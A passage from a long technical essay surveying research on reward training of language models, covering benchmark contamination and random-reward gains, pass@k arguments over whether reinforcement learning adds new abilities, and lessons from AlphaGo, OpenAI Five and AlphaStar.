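Qwen also gave the correct final answer to 53.6 percent of the truncated MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4 percent for Llama. On LiveMathBench, the newest test, Qwen's figure was 2.0 percent. This pattern is hard to explain without contamination, meaning that the pretraining data included test problems. AIME 2024 was public before DeepSeek released the base model for R1-Zero, so memorization could have contributed to R1-Zero's result on it as well.

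If the benchmark is contaminated, random rewards can raise a model's score by making it better at retrieving memorised answers without making it better at mathematics. The tokens of a memorised answer already have high probabilities, and clipping raises them further. The results on AIME 2025, which appeared too late for the models to have it in their training data, are consistent with this explanation. In Shao's experiments, correct rewards had a clear advantage on that test, while the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

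But memory is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when they changed the numbers, and therefore the answers, in familiar problems. It stopped using code when they retold the same problem as a different story. The model seems to have learned how to solve familiar types of problems, not just memorized answers, though this falls short of general mathematical skill.

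Later work has not settled the matter. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) finds that incorrect rewards also improved a newer model, Qwen3-8B, across six tests, but did not help Llama or OLMo. It attributes the gain to memorised answers, although the signs of memorisation were weaker than in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) cites another study in which random rewards did not consistently improve reasoning and sometimes made it worse. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) treats the question as open. It lists the strength of the model as a third possible explanation, alongside clipping and contamination, because some researchers calculate that the clipping bias is too small to matter and have seen gains in models other than Qwen.

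Shao and colleagues have become more cautious since the first version of *Spurious Rewards*. In that version, from June 2025, they suggested that reward training was bringing out useful reasoning learned during pretraining. In the February 2026 revision, they warned that large gains from random rewards need not reflect real improvement in ability. In the ICML version, they recommend training with spurious rewards as a control, so that researchers can see how much of a gain remains without an informative reward.

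### What correct rewards add

Reward training does more than bring out what pretraining has already taught, even on the evidence from Shao's group, although these results have encouraged the view that it does only that. With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B first used more code, as it did with the other rewards, but then used less as its reasoning in ordinary language became more accurate. Correct rewards also raised its score when the researchers gave no credit for answers that contained Python.

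Wu and colleagues tested the view on problems that no model could have seen. Their RandomCalculation dataset consists of arithmetic expressions that a program builds at random, with 1 to 20 steps. Many of the answers are long decimals that a model almost never gets exactly right, so with a pass/fail reward nearly every group would fail and training would be unstable. The researchers used a graded reward instead:

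r = 1 − 0.5 min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 min(|a − b| / |b|, 1),

where a is the model's answer and b is the correct one (a tiny constant, omitted here, prevents division by zero). If the correct answer is 100, an answer of 100.4 earns about 0.80 and an answer of 90 earns 0.45.

With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily on problems with 5 and 10 steps. Its average reward eventually exceeded the reward it had earned before training with the best of 16 answers to each problem. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain, and inverted rewards quickly ruined the model's performance.

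Beating the best of 16 samples suggests that reward did more than make the model's good answers more frequent, though studies of pass@k set a harder test because they draw many more samples. The model could already do single steps of arithmetic accurately. On Wu's interpretation, it learned from reward to combine these steps into long calculations, so the reward extended an ability that pretraining had provided.

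Wu and colleagues' experiment does not rule out mathematical strength as the cause of the random-reward gains, although they concluded that it did and attributed the gains to contamination. A random reward can help only if the model already favours a method that works better than its others, as Qwen did with code on MATH-500. There may be no such method for long sums, in which case random rewards would fail on them with or without contamination.

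The base model still mattered on the clean problems. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct received the same training with correct rewards and never exceeded its own best-of-16 score. Results on Countdown also suggest that the base model matters. Qwen and Llama began with similarly low scores there, so Qwen's later lead is unlikely to have come from remembered answers.

Small budgets have therefore worked, in a limited sense, on uncontaminated tasks. Training on RandomCalculation used only 700 problems for each level of difficulty, and a program supplied the problems and answers, so no human judgements were needed. But 700 problems is far more than one, the graded reward gave more information than pass or fail, and the model made many attempts at each problem. The one-example results on MATH-500 come from a test that was probably in Qwen's pretraining data. To estimate fairly how much a model can gain from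 one example, researchers would need newly written problems and a random-reward control.

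## Controlled tests of what must be learned before reward can work

Random rewards raised Qwen's scores by strengthening behaviour it already had, while correct rewards on fresh arithmetic seemed to teach it something more. Since 2025, researchers have argued over which of these is typical, and the answer affects how much feedback reward training needs. If a base model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, reward only has to pick out behaviour the model already has, which takes about 10 bits by the count used earlier. If the model never solves the problem, reward has no correct attempt to reinforce.

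### Solving a problem at least once

The usual evidence in this argument is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, the chance that it succeeds at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model has a 1 percent chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt (p = 0.01), it has a 72 percent chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts. Allowing a large number of attempts, k, therefore reveals solutions that a model can produce but rarely does. If reward training adds abilities, the trained model should solve problems that the base model misses even at large k. If it only makes existing solutions more frequent, the trained model's lead over the base model should shrink as k grows.

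*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen and Llama base models with reward-trained versions of them, and found that the trained models' lead did shrink as the number of attempts per problem, k, increased. The trained models were well ahead at k = 1, but the base models caught up somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them on every mathematics benchmark. On one benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 percent more of the problems than its trained version at k = 128.

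Reward training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 20 percent of attempts and problem B in 2 percent. After reward training, it solves A in 90 percent of attempts and never solves B. Its average pass@1 has risen from 11 to 45 percent, but its average pass@256 has fallen from nearly 100 to 50 percent. In one of Yue's runs, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent while pass@256 declined.

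Yue and colleagues concluded that current reward training does not give models new ways of reasoning. A base model could solve nearly every AIME 2024 problem that its reward-trained version could, and it already gave a high probability to the trained version's solutions. Distillation from a stronger model, by contrast, raised pass@k at every k they tested. Reward training is still useful, since a model that needs two attempts is much more practical than one that needs 256.

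One objection is that a lucky guess counts as a solution. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that picked one at random would have a 64 percent chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Yue's group therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems each model had solved. On a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had produced at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the base model had done so for 5 of 6, leaving out an ambiguous case, and the trained model for 4 of 6. The results in programming followed the same pattern, and guessing is nearly impossible there because an answer has to pass every test. The manual checks cover few problems, but luck probably explains only a small part of the result.

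### New combinations of known skills

Other researchers reached the opposite conclusion. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) cites ProRL (Liu and colleagues, 2025) for the argument that prolonged reward training can let a model solve some problems that its base model fails to solve even with extensive sampling.

*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested a model on functions that transform strings of letters. For example, f might reverse a string and g might repeat its first letter, so that g(f(abc)) is ccba. The model first learned each function separately. Reward training on combinations of two functions then taught it combinations it had not seen, including some of more than two functions. The skill of combining also carried over to a different task, as long as the model already knew that task's basic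 skills. Next-token training on the same data produced none of these results.

However, the model learned to combine functions only when it was rewarded for combining them. When Yuan and colleagues rewarded it only for applying single functions, it became excellent at that but still could not combine them. They also argue that Yue's finding holds only for tasks on which the base model already does well.

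Neither side could settle the matter with ordinary language models, because nobody outside the companies that train them knows exactly what is in their pretraining data. A model that seems to produce a new combination may have been trained on thousands of similar ones. Researchers can avoid this problem by writing the pretraining data themselves.

### Word problems made from graphs

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, did this with artificial word problems. A program draws a graph in which each node is a quantity and each arrow points from one quantity to another that depends on it. It then fills in the numbers and turns the graph into a story about a zoo, a school system or a film festival. In one story, a city has three public high schools, the same number of elementary schools and two medical schools, and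 a later step uses the total of eight. A problem's difficulty is measured by the number of arithmetic operations it requires.

Because the program has access to the graph, it can check every step of a solution. It counts an answer as correct only if the model gets the final number right and calculates every intermediate quantity correctly from the right earlier quantities. This removes nearly all lucky guesses from pass@k.

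The model was a transformer with 100 million weights, about one-eightieth the size of the Llama model in the Thinking Machines experiments. Zhang and his co-authors trained it from scratch on 10 billion tokens of these problems with worked solutions, then with GRPO on about 200,000 further problems. If they also made six attempts per problem here, as they report for a later test, the model had 1.2 million rewarded episodes and received at most 1.2 million bits of reward.

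### Longer problems

The depth test measured whether the model could learn from reward to solve longer problems than those in its pretraining data, which had 2 to 10 operations. With up to 128 attempts per problem, the pretrained model solved nearly all problems of those lengths, some with 11 to 14 operations, and almost none with 15 to 20. The researchers then used reward to train separate copies of the model on problems of different lengths.

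On problems with 2 to 10 operations, every copy improved at pass@1 and none improved at pass@128, which is the pattern Yue found. On longer problems, the result depended on which problems the reward training had used. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 on problems of that length and on those with 15 to 20, by up to 42 percentage points. When the training problems had 7 to 10 operations or 17 to 20, the reward levelled off and the model learned little.

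The productive range, which Zhang's group calls the model's edge of competence, consists of problems that the model usually fails but sometimes solves given many attempts. These problems give GRPO the mix of right and wrong answers it needs, and training on them also helped the model with problems that the base model had almost never solved. The researchers recommend choosing training problems from this range and choosing again as the model improves.

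They think this reconciles the two camps, because Yue tested mathematics and programming, which pretraining covers heavily, while Yuan used an artificial task that pretraining hardly covers. This is plausible, but contest problems that a base model solves once in hundreds of attempts seem closer to the limit of its ability than to the middle, and Yue's trained models did not outperform the base models on them at large k.

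A related test varied the share of longer problems in pretraining. A larger share always led to a better final model, but reward training added the most when the share was moderate. When 20 percent of the pretraining problems were near the top of the range, reward training added more than 22 points to pass@128 on problems with 15 to 20 operations. With a larger share, the model had already learned more during pretraining, and reward training added less.

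More informative feedback also helped. When four-fifths of the reward came from the correctness of the steps and one-fifth from the final answer, pass@1 on the longest problems rose by 4 to 5 percent. The program can check every step here without extra work, but someone would have to judge each step of an ordinary proof or essay.

### Unfamiliar settings

The breadth test measured how much a model must read about a setting in pretraining before reward can work there. In pretraining, the model saw zoo problems of every length from 2 to 20 operations. It saw few or no school problems, and in the main test any it did see had only two operations each. Reward training then used problems of every length from both settings. Further tests changed the mixture in reward training or allowed longer school problems in pretraining.

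| School problems in pretraining | School problems in reward training | Result on school problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | No transfer |
| 0.1%, two operations only | 50% | No transfer |
| 1%, two operations only | 50% | Strong transfer, even at 20 operations |
| 1%, two operations only | 0 to 1% | Little transfer |
| 1%, two operations only | 10% | Pass@128 rose by more than 76 points |
| 0.1%, from 2 to 20 operations | None | Substantial transfer |

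In the third row, the model had never seen a long school problem with a solution, but after reward training it could solve school problems with 20 operations. It must have combined the methods it knew from zoo problems with the little it knew about schools. Its solutions to short problems mostly had the same structure as zoo problems from its training, but more of its solutions to longer problems had new structures.

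The first two rows show that reward training did not make up for what pretraining had left out, even though half of the training problems, about 100,000, concerned schools.

One percent still amounted to at least 49,000 problems, since no problem was longer than 2,048 tokens and the 10 billion tokens contained at least 4.9 million of them. A tenth of that share, or at least 4,900 problems, was too few when the examples were two-operation problems, but the last row shows transfer from the same share when the examples included long problems. The share needed therefore depends on what the examples contain, and 1 percent is not a general threshold.

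The failure at zero may also be partly due to missing vocabulary rather than missing reasoning skills, though it would still be a failure of pretraining. A model pretrained on no text about schools has to write their names in its solution before it can earn any reward, and it is unlikely to produce those words.

### Whether to spend computation on mid-training or reward

Zhang and colleagues also compared ways of dividing a fixed amount of computation between reward training and mid-training, the extra stage of text prediction that often comes before it. Training a network to predict a token takes about six operations per weight. GRPO takes about ten, because the network also has to generate the token and a frozen reference copy has to process it. With N problems, r attempts at each and L tokens per attempt, reward training therefore costs as much as predicting

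T = (10/6) N r L tokens.

For one problem with six attempts of 2,048 tokens each, this comes to 20,480 tokens. The model gets at most six bits of reward from them.

Both stages used mainly problems with 11 to 14 operations. On new problems of that length, the model had the best pass@1 when most of the computation went to mid-training and a fifth went to reward training. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, it did better when most of the computation went to reward training, and combining the two stages beat reward training alone by 10.8 percent. With at least four times as much computation, though, reward training alone had the highest pass@128 on the longest problems. Mid-training therefore seems to have saved computation in this setting without adding any ability that reward training alone could not produce.

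The saving also came from demonstrations, since the mid-training text contained worked solutions to problems of the same length as those in reward training. Llama's gains in Gandhi's Countdown experiments came from demonstrations too.

Experiments on larger systems, in which agents use software tools, show a similar pattern. In *MidTool* (2026), mid-trained models began reward training with clearly higher rewards and improved much faster at first. Models without mid-training needed many more steps but eventually nearly caught up in the training environment. Within that environment, mid-training mostly reduced the number of rewarded episodes needed. The mid-trained models still did better on other tests of tool use, so they had also gained skills that worked elsewhere.

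*Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) draws a more cautious conclusion. After supervised fine-tuning, a mid-trained model solved 63.2 percent of a set of real software problems, compared with 61.2 percent for a model without mid-training. After 20 steps of reward training, the figures were 63.0 and 60.4 percent. The mid-trained model kept its lead, but one short run of each model cannot show that mid-training increases the gain from reward training.

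These results suggest that developers could choose mid-training text to teach the skills that reward training will need, as *Primitives and Paths* (2026) proposes, instead of choosing it for the highest score before reward training begins.

### From 100 million weights to four billion

Zhang's experiments support a qualified version of the claim about pretraining. A small amount of the right knowledge can be enough for a model to learn, through reward, combinations that it never read. A model that lacks this knowledge does not gain it from reward, at least not from a few hundred thousand problems. But the model was tiny, it was trained only on artificial arithmetic, and all the reward training used one algorithm. The pretraining text also consisted of worked solutions, so what the model needed from pretraining was as much a short demonstration as a concept.

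Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, used more ordinary conditions. They pretrained a model with one billion weights on 50 billion tokens of web pages, reference works, scientific papers and mathematics. They saved copies along the way and trained each one with GRPO, using reward on mathematics problems. For the copy saved after only 4 billion tokens, reward training raised accuracy on school problems from about 2 to about 18 percent. A fifth of the text was mathematics, so this copy had been trained on roughly 800 million tokens of it. Some runs from such early copies failed to improve, so 4 billion tokens was probably close to the minimum the model needed.

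Reward training worked less well on contest problems. A model four times as large did better before reward training but gained no more from it than the small one. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical and reasoning text to the small model's pretraining substantially increased its gain from reward. This result, from natural text and a model ten times the size of Zhang's, agrees with Zhang's conclusion that the content of pretraining limits what reward can add. The experiment did not repeat the breadth test, so the figures of 0.1 and 1 percent still come only from Zhang's model.

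Bansal and colleagues also offer a different explanation for Yue's result. In their experiments, reward training raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when applied directly to a base model. When supervised fine-tuning came first, reward training raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. They suggest that fine-tuning has already shown the model the solutions, so reward training mostly makes the best ones more common. This does not fit Yue's mathematics experiments well, because those also applied reward directly to base models. And 32 attempts may be too few to tell, since some of Yue's base models overtook the reward-trained models only after a hundred or more.

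### Shortcuts in an artificial grammar

Abdulsalam's group tested much larger numbers of attempts. They trained a small transformer to rewrite strings of letters by fixed rules, such as replacing "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". The model had to reduce a long string to a single target letter within 256 tokens. On the harder problems, applying the rules one at a time would take too many tokens, so the model needed valid shortcuts, such as combining the two rules above to replace "bae" directly with "a". The pretraining data contained no shortcuts. The reward was 1 for a correctly formatted solution that ended with the right letter and 0 otherwise.

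On the two hardest levels, the base model solved none of the 32 test problems in 1,024 attempts each. After reward training, it solved problems at these levels within 16 attempts. Valid shortcuts that combined successive rules began to spread after about 5,000 rounds of training and became more common than single rules only after about 12,500, so a short run would have missed them.

Abdulsalam and colleagues also varied the pretraining data. In some versions, replacements that shortened the string tended to follow one another, as they do in a solution. In a control version, these replacements were about as common but more scattered. Reward training produced many shortcuts after the first kind of pretraining and few after the control. The model therefore needed examples of the rules working in sequence, not just frequent examples of each rule. These sequences helped even though they did not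 demonstrate shortcuts and were not aimed at a goal.

The effect also appeared in Qwen3-4B, a language model with four billion weights. It learned to simplify logic circuits, first from examples that removed one gate at a time and then from reward. After reward training, it was tested on 40 problems at each of four levels of difficulty, and it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of them within 16 attempts. Before reward training, it had rarely solved any of these problems within 1,024 attempts. It also applied one shortcut correctly in seven of nine circuits, although neither the examples nor the reward training had required it.

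These results count against the view that reward only makes complete solutions more frequent. However, the harder problems were hard only because the plain solution did not fit the token limit. With a longer limit, the base model might have solved some of them the slow way. Reward taught the model to compress a procedure it already had, which is a narrower skill than discovering a new kind of mathematics.

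### Whether skills combine without practice

Even if reward can build combinations of skills, most of the evidence suggests that rewarding each basic skill separately does not teach a model to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), reward training on separate mathematical skills often brought accuracy on each above 69 percent, but in almost all cases the models failed on problems that needed two of them together. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that practice on combined tasks carries over to the separate skills better than the reverse.

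Rewarding combinations works much better, and at a larger scale than Yuan's experiments might suggest. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins existing mathematics problems so that the answer to one is needed for the next. It trained models with 4 to 30 billion weights on either single problems or pairs, then tested them on chains of three.

| Model size | Trained on single problems | Trained on pairs |
|---|---|---|
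| 4 billion | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied models as they learned Countdown puzzles from reward. The models also solved puzzles with more numbers and with arrangements of operations they had not practised. They learned balanced arrangements, which split the calculation evenly between two parts, before deep and lopsided ones, and remained unreliable on some of the lopsided ones.

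It is less clear whether reward can teach a model to combine skills when it has never seen a combination. Yuan's results suggest that it can, but *Select and Improve* (2026) reports a case where it did not. Models learned separate calculations in an unfamiliar arithmetic and then had reward training on chains of three to five of them. Reward improved their performance on these chains only if their earlier examples had included chains of two, even though models without those examples could do every calculation involved. Abdulsalam and colleagues point out that Yuan began with a large pretrained model, which had probably seen many kinds of combination already, and this may explain the difference. Chains of three to five may also have been too hard to start with, whereas Yuan's models practised on simpler combinations.

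## Go and the case for learning without pretraining

The language models in the last two sections all trained on text before they trained on reward. The best-known counterexample comes from Go, a board game in which two players place black and white stones on a 19 by 19 grid, each trying to control more of it. DeepMind first built a champion program that began by imitating people, then a year later a stronger one that used no human games.

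### From human games to self-play

Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, described the first program, AlphaGo. Its policy network learned to predict human moves from 30 million positions on an online Go server, and on new positions it picked the human's move 57.0 percent of the time. It then trained by self-play against earlier versions of itself, using policy gradients with a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Afterward, it beat the version trained only on human moves in more than 80 percent of games.

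During a match, AlphaGo also used tree search, which looks ahead by trying possible moves and replies. The imitation network guided this search better than the stronger reward-trained network. The researchers thought this was because people consider a range of promising moves, while reward training concentrates on a single best one. Yue's group later found a similar narrowing in language models.

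*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) presented AlphaGo Zero, which started from random weights and learned only from self-play.

### How search gives every move a target

AlphaGo's policy-gradient rule rewards the blunders in a won game along with the good moves. AlphaGo Zero learns more from each game because its search produces a separate target for every move:

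1. The network looks at the position and outputs a probability p for each move and a value v, which estimates who will win.
2. The program runs 1,600 simulations from that position. At each step of a simulation, it follows the move with the highest Q + U, where Q is the average value of the positions that the move has led to so far, and U = cP√M / (1 + N). Here P is the network's probability for the move, N is how often the search has tried it, M is how often the search has tried all the moves from that position, and c is a constant. U is largest for moves that the network favours but the search has rarely tried.
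3. Each move's share of the visits becomes its target probability π. (After the first 30 moves of a game, the most visited move gets all the probability.)
4. The program plays a move and repeats the process until the game ends. The rules then determine the result z, which is 1 if the player to move in that position went on to win and −1 otherwise.
5. Training reduces (z − v)² − Σₐ πₐ log pₐ, plus a small penalty on large weights.

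Suppose the network gives a sacrifice a probability of 5 percent, but the positions after it keep getting high evaluations, and the search visits it in 1,000 of the 1,600 simulations. Training then moves the network's probability for the sacrifice toward 62.5 percent, even if the player later loses the game through an unrelated mistake. The next search starts from these better probabilities and finds even better moves.

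AlphaGo Zero's main run lasted three days and 4.9 million games. The game results supplied at most 4.9 million bits, slightly less than the 5.3 million that DeepSeek-R1-Zero could have received. AlphaGo Zero learned mostly by computing the consequences of rules it already had. If a game lasts about 150 moves and each search takes 0.4 seconds, playing the games one at a time would have taken about nine years.

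### Human moves against self-play

The researchers also trained a network of the same design to predict human moves, and gave it the same kind of search.

| | Trained on human moves | Trained by self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Training time | 3 days | 3 days |
| Professional moves predicted | 54.3% | 49.0% |
| Error in predicting who won professional games | 0.207 | 0.177 |
| Playing strength | Stronger at first | Stronger within 24 hours |

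(The text of the paper credits the human-trained network with the better predictions of who won, but the table in the same paper has it the other way round.)

The self-play network predicted professionals' moves less accurately than the network trained on human games, but it played much better and beat that network. If it played games at a steady rate, it had completed at most about 1.6 million when it overtook the human-trained network. By that measure, training on human games was equivalent to no more than about 1.6 million games of self-play. But the human-trained network had no reward training, so the comparison doesn't show how many fewer games AlphaGo Zero would have needed if it had started from human moves.

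AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) attributed the program's strength to freedom from the limits of human knowledge. A test in the paper suggests that much of the gain came from better network design. On the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75 percent of games, a newer type of network added over 600 points, and using one network both to choose moves and to evaluate positions added about 600 more. The final AlphaGo Zero, which trained for 40 days, was 1,446 points ahead of the version that beat Lee.

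AlphaGo Master is a closer comparison because it used the same learning method and type of network but started from human games. The final version of AlphaGo Zero beat it by 89 games to 11. Master also used handcrafted features, so this match did not isolate the effect of human data either, but it does show that human games were not necessary to reach this level of play.

AlphaGo Zero evidently learned concepts as well as moves. It discovered standard corner sequences, and its play came to reflect influence and territory. It learned ladders only much later in training, although human beginners learn these long capturing sequences early.

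### Four things that Go provides

Four features of Go made this possible:

- **Exact rules.** The program can work out precisely what position follows any move, so its search is reliable.
- **A free simulator.** A game costs only computation, and the program can play millions of them without wearing anything out.
- **An exact reward.** The rules determine who has won, so there is no reward model to exploit.
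- **A well-matched opponent.** A player that faces itself wins about half the time, however weak or strong it is.

The last of these most affects how much reward feedback is needed, because a success rate of one half gives a full bit per game, the maximum for a pass/fail reward. Go has a vast number of positions, but under self-play it isn't a rich domain in the sense used here. Even when both players move at random, one of them wins and earns reward. In mathematics, researchers have to choose problems at the edge of a model's competence, whereas self-play automatically supplies an opponent of the right strength.

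The same method also worked for chess and shogi. AlphaZero, the program in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), started from random play and reached a superhuman level in both games within 24 hours.

### Dota 2 without human games

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five players try to destroy each other's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, which learned to play without data from human games. A match lasts about 20,000 steps, compared with 150 moves in Go. Players see only part of the map, and OpenAI Five chose among 8,000 to 80,000 actions at a typical step.

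The agent used PPO without any search. In training, it played 80 percent of its games against its current self and 20 percent against older versions. In April 2019 it beat the world champions, Team OG, two games to none. It then won 99.4 percent of 7,257 games against the public. Opponents abandoned 3,140 of those games, which count as wins, and the agent won 99 percent of the rest.

Even with a simulator, training took 180 days, spread over ten months, and about 770 petaflop/s-days of computation, or roughly 7 × 10²² operations. The system processed about a million frames per second. At that rate, it would have finished the reward training of the Minecraft agent VPT in less than five hours.

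A win after 20,000 steps was also too rare a signal, so the designers added rewards for events such as collecting resources. Berner and colleagues considered these rewards important for successful training. Scripts set the order in which the agent bought items, and it played with only 17 of the game's 117 characters. It received data about each unit instead of screen images. OpenAI Five had no human demonstrations, but its reward and scripts contained a good deal of human knowledge about Dota.

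### StarCraft II with human games

DeepMind took the other approach with AlphaStar in 2019. StarCraft II is a war game in which players build an economy while building an army, with about 10²⁶ possible choices at each step. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues explained in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* why self-play alone has trouble with the game. An agent that fights well with ground units will do worse if it starts to build aircraft, because it hasn't yet learned to use them. It would have to carry out thousands of steps correctly before the change improved its results, and random exploration almost never produces such a sequence.

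A well-matched opponent is also harder to provide. Strategy A may beat B, B may beat C, and C may beat A, so an agent that plays only itself can cycle through the same strategies without getting stronger. AlphaStar trained in a league of current and past agents, some of which were trained only to find weaknesses in the others.

The agent first learned to imitate 971,000 recorded human games, which alone made it better than 84 percent of ranked players. During reward training, a penalty kept it close to the imitation policy, and extra rewards encouraged it to follow strategies sampled from human games. The final agents ranked above 99.8 percent of players.

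Ablations show how much each use of the human data contributed.

| Use of human data | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation, without reward training | 936 |
| Imitation, then reward | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for leaving the imitation policy | 1,400 |
| The same, with rewards for following human strategies | 1,540 |

Without human data, the agent was weaker than the game's own "very easy" opponent, which was rated 418. Vinyals and colleagues called their use of human data critical. When the agent only started from imitation, reward training added just 84 points. Most of the further gain came from using human behaviour throughout training, as it did for VPT in Minecraft. These results support the value of demonstrations more than the value of concepts.

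These runs used one map, one match-up and 10 billion steps, a small fraction of the full training budget. With far more computation, or with hand-designed rewards like those used for Dota, an agent trained without human data might have done much better.

### Was reinforcement learning unimpressive before language models?

Contrary to one argument for pretraining, reinforcement learning performed impressively in rich domains before it had language models to start from. OpenAI Five learned without any text or human games, and in 2019 it beat world champions at a long game with hidden information. DreamerV3 later found diamonds in Minecraft without human data.

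The argument is stronger as a claim about how much training and human effort these agents needed and how narrow their abilities were. Each agent learned one game, and mastering Dota took months of training and a reward designed by people who knew the game. AlphaStar supports learning from human data first, but not the idea that language was what was missing.

### The era of experience

David Silver, who led much of the work on AlphaGo, draws the opposite lesson from these games. He and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, set out their position in a 2025 essay, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. *The pros and cons of reinforcement learning in physical science* (Harris, 2025) reports a talk from that year in which Silver contrasted an "era of human data" with an "era of experience", in which a system learns as a baby does, by acting and observing what happens.

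He argues that human data limit a system in two ways. A language model learns from what people have already written, and people then judge its answers, so it is unlikely to be rewarded for an idea that they fail to recognise as good. Kahn (2026), in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves to found his own AI*, illustrates this with move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol. The expert commentators thought the move was a mistake, and human raters would probably have marked it down, but it helped AlphaGo win.

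Move 37 is a good reason to avoid human judgements as the final reward, but not to avoid human data at the start. Finding that move required a reward from the game itself, but the AlphaGo that played it had first learned by imitating human games, and it still found a move that people would have rejected.

### Whether pretraining can trap a model

Han, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argued more specifically against starting from human data. They hypothesised that predicting the next token can leave a model in a local minimum of reasoning, from which later reward training cannot easily improve it. A model that reads "5+3=8" and "2+1=3" can reduce its error by learning that "=" comes after the second number, without learning to add. Most text also gives people's conclusions without the reasoning that led to them.

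The experiment tested this with agents trained to play Go on a 9 by 9 board. One learned from reward alone. The others first imitated games by the top 100 players, then trained on reward with a penalty for moving away from the imitation policy. The reward-only agent won 66 percent of games against the agent with a penalty weight of 0.1 and 92 percent against the one with a weight of 0.5.

A stronger penalty made the pretrained agent worse, which suggests that the penalty did at least part of the harm. Han and colleagues accepted that both kinds of agent could reach the same optimal policy with unlimited training and no penalty. They argued that language models need such a penalty because they otherwise learn to earn reward with gibberish. But in StarCraft a similar penalty raised AlphaStar's rating by 380 points. Staying close to human play probably harms an agent more on a small board, where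 it can easily find good moves by itself, than in a game where useful strategies are almost impossible to discover.

In another of their experiments, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights had to pick out vectors at right angles to a given one. Reward training raised its accuracy on new problems from 89 to 93 percent. When the researchers first fine-tuned it on questions with bare answers, it finished at 80 percent, because it had learned to answer without working through the problem. Both versions had the same pretraining, so the result is about the fine-tuning examples. It fits Gandhi's finding that examples with useful reasoning habits helped Llama learn from reward, even when the answers in those examples were wrong.

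The researchers suggested training a model with reward on artificial tasks that have far fewer possible tokens than ordinary text, then transferring it to language. They considered it infeasible to train a language model from random weights on reward in ordinary text, because there are about 40,000 possible tokens. They left open which tasks would work and how to make the transfer.

### Ineffable Intelligence

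Silver has since founded Ineffable Intelligence, a London company, to pursue his approach. It aims to build a "superlearner", which Index Ventures' *The Superlearner* describes as a system that will discover all knowledge from its own experience without relying on human data. Sequoia's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* summarizes the approach as "No pre-training. No imitation." Both firms are investors, so these are statements of ambition, not independent assessments.

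FutureSearch, a forecasting firm, puts the company's funding at $1.1 billion. Fortune (2026) reported in September that the company had hired six senior researchers and executives as "cofounders". Three of them had worked on AlphaStar, the system that depended most clearly on human games. The company does not appear to have published any research results yet, so the best evidence for its approach is still the older work on games.

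### Predicting without human data

AlphaGo Zero used no human data, but its training loss still consists almost entirely of prediction errors, because the network learns to predict the result of its own search and the winner of its own games. A single network trained on both predictions played better than separate networks trained on each, apparently because both tasks shaped the same features. MuZero also learns its own model of a game instead of being given the rules, so exact rules are not always necessary.

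An agent could also pretrain without human data by exploring without reward and learning to predict what it sees before it receives a task, as the agents in the unsupervised benchmark did. Silver's objection to learning from people therefore does little to weaken the wider claim about pretraining. The benchmark results were disappointing, but not because the agents had imitated people.

### Tasks without an exact reward

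The main reply to Silver is that few real tasks resemble Go. At the event where Silver spoke, the physicist Kyle Cranmer said that reinforcement learning works well when experiments are fast and essentially free, but that experiments on real physical systems take time and money. His colleague Thea Klaeboe Åarrestad gave the example of the magnets that steer protons around the Large Hadron Collider. An agent could in principle learn to control them by trial and error, but one error could melt the beam pipe. Harris reports that Silver agreed the method suits areas where mistakes are small.

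Formal mathematics is one area outside games that meets the conditions. A program can check a formal proof exactly, so Silver's AlphaProof project could treat proving theorems as a game, with a reward for each correct proof. It reached silver-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad problems in 2024. Summaries and advice can't be checked this way, and they involve no opponent to beat. The number of attempts is a problem even where the outcome is clear. If each of AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million games had been an hour-long laboratory experiment, running them one after another would have taken about 560 years.

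## What theory says pretraining can and cannot save

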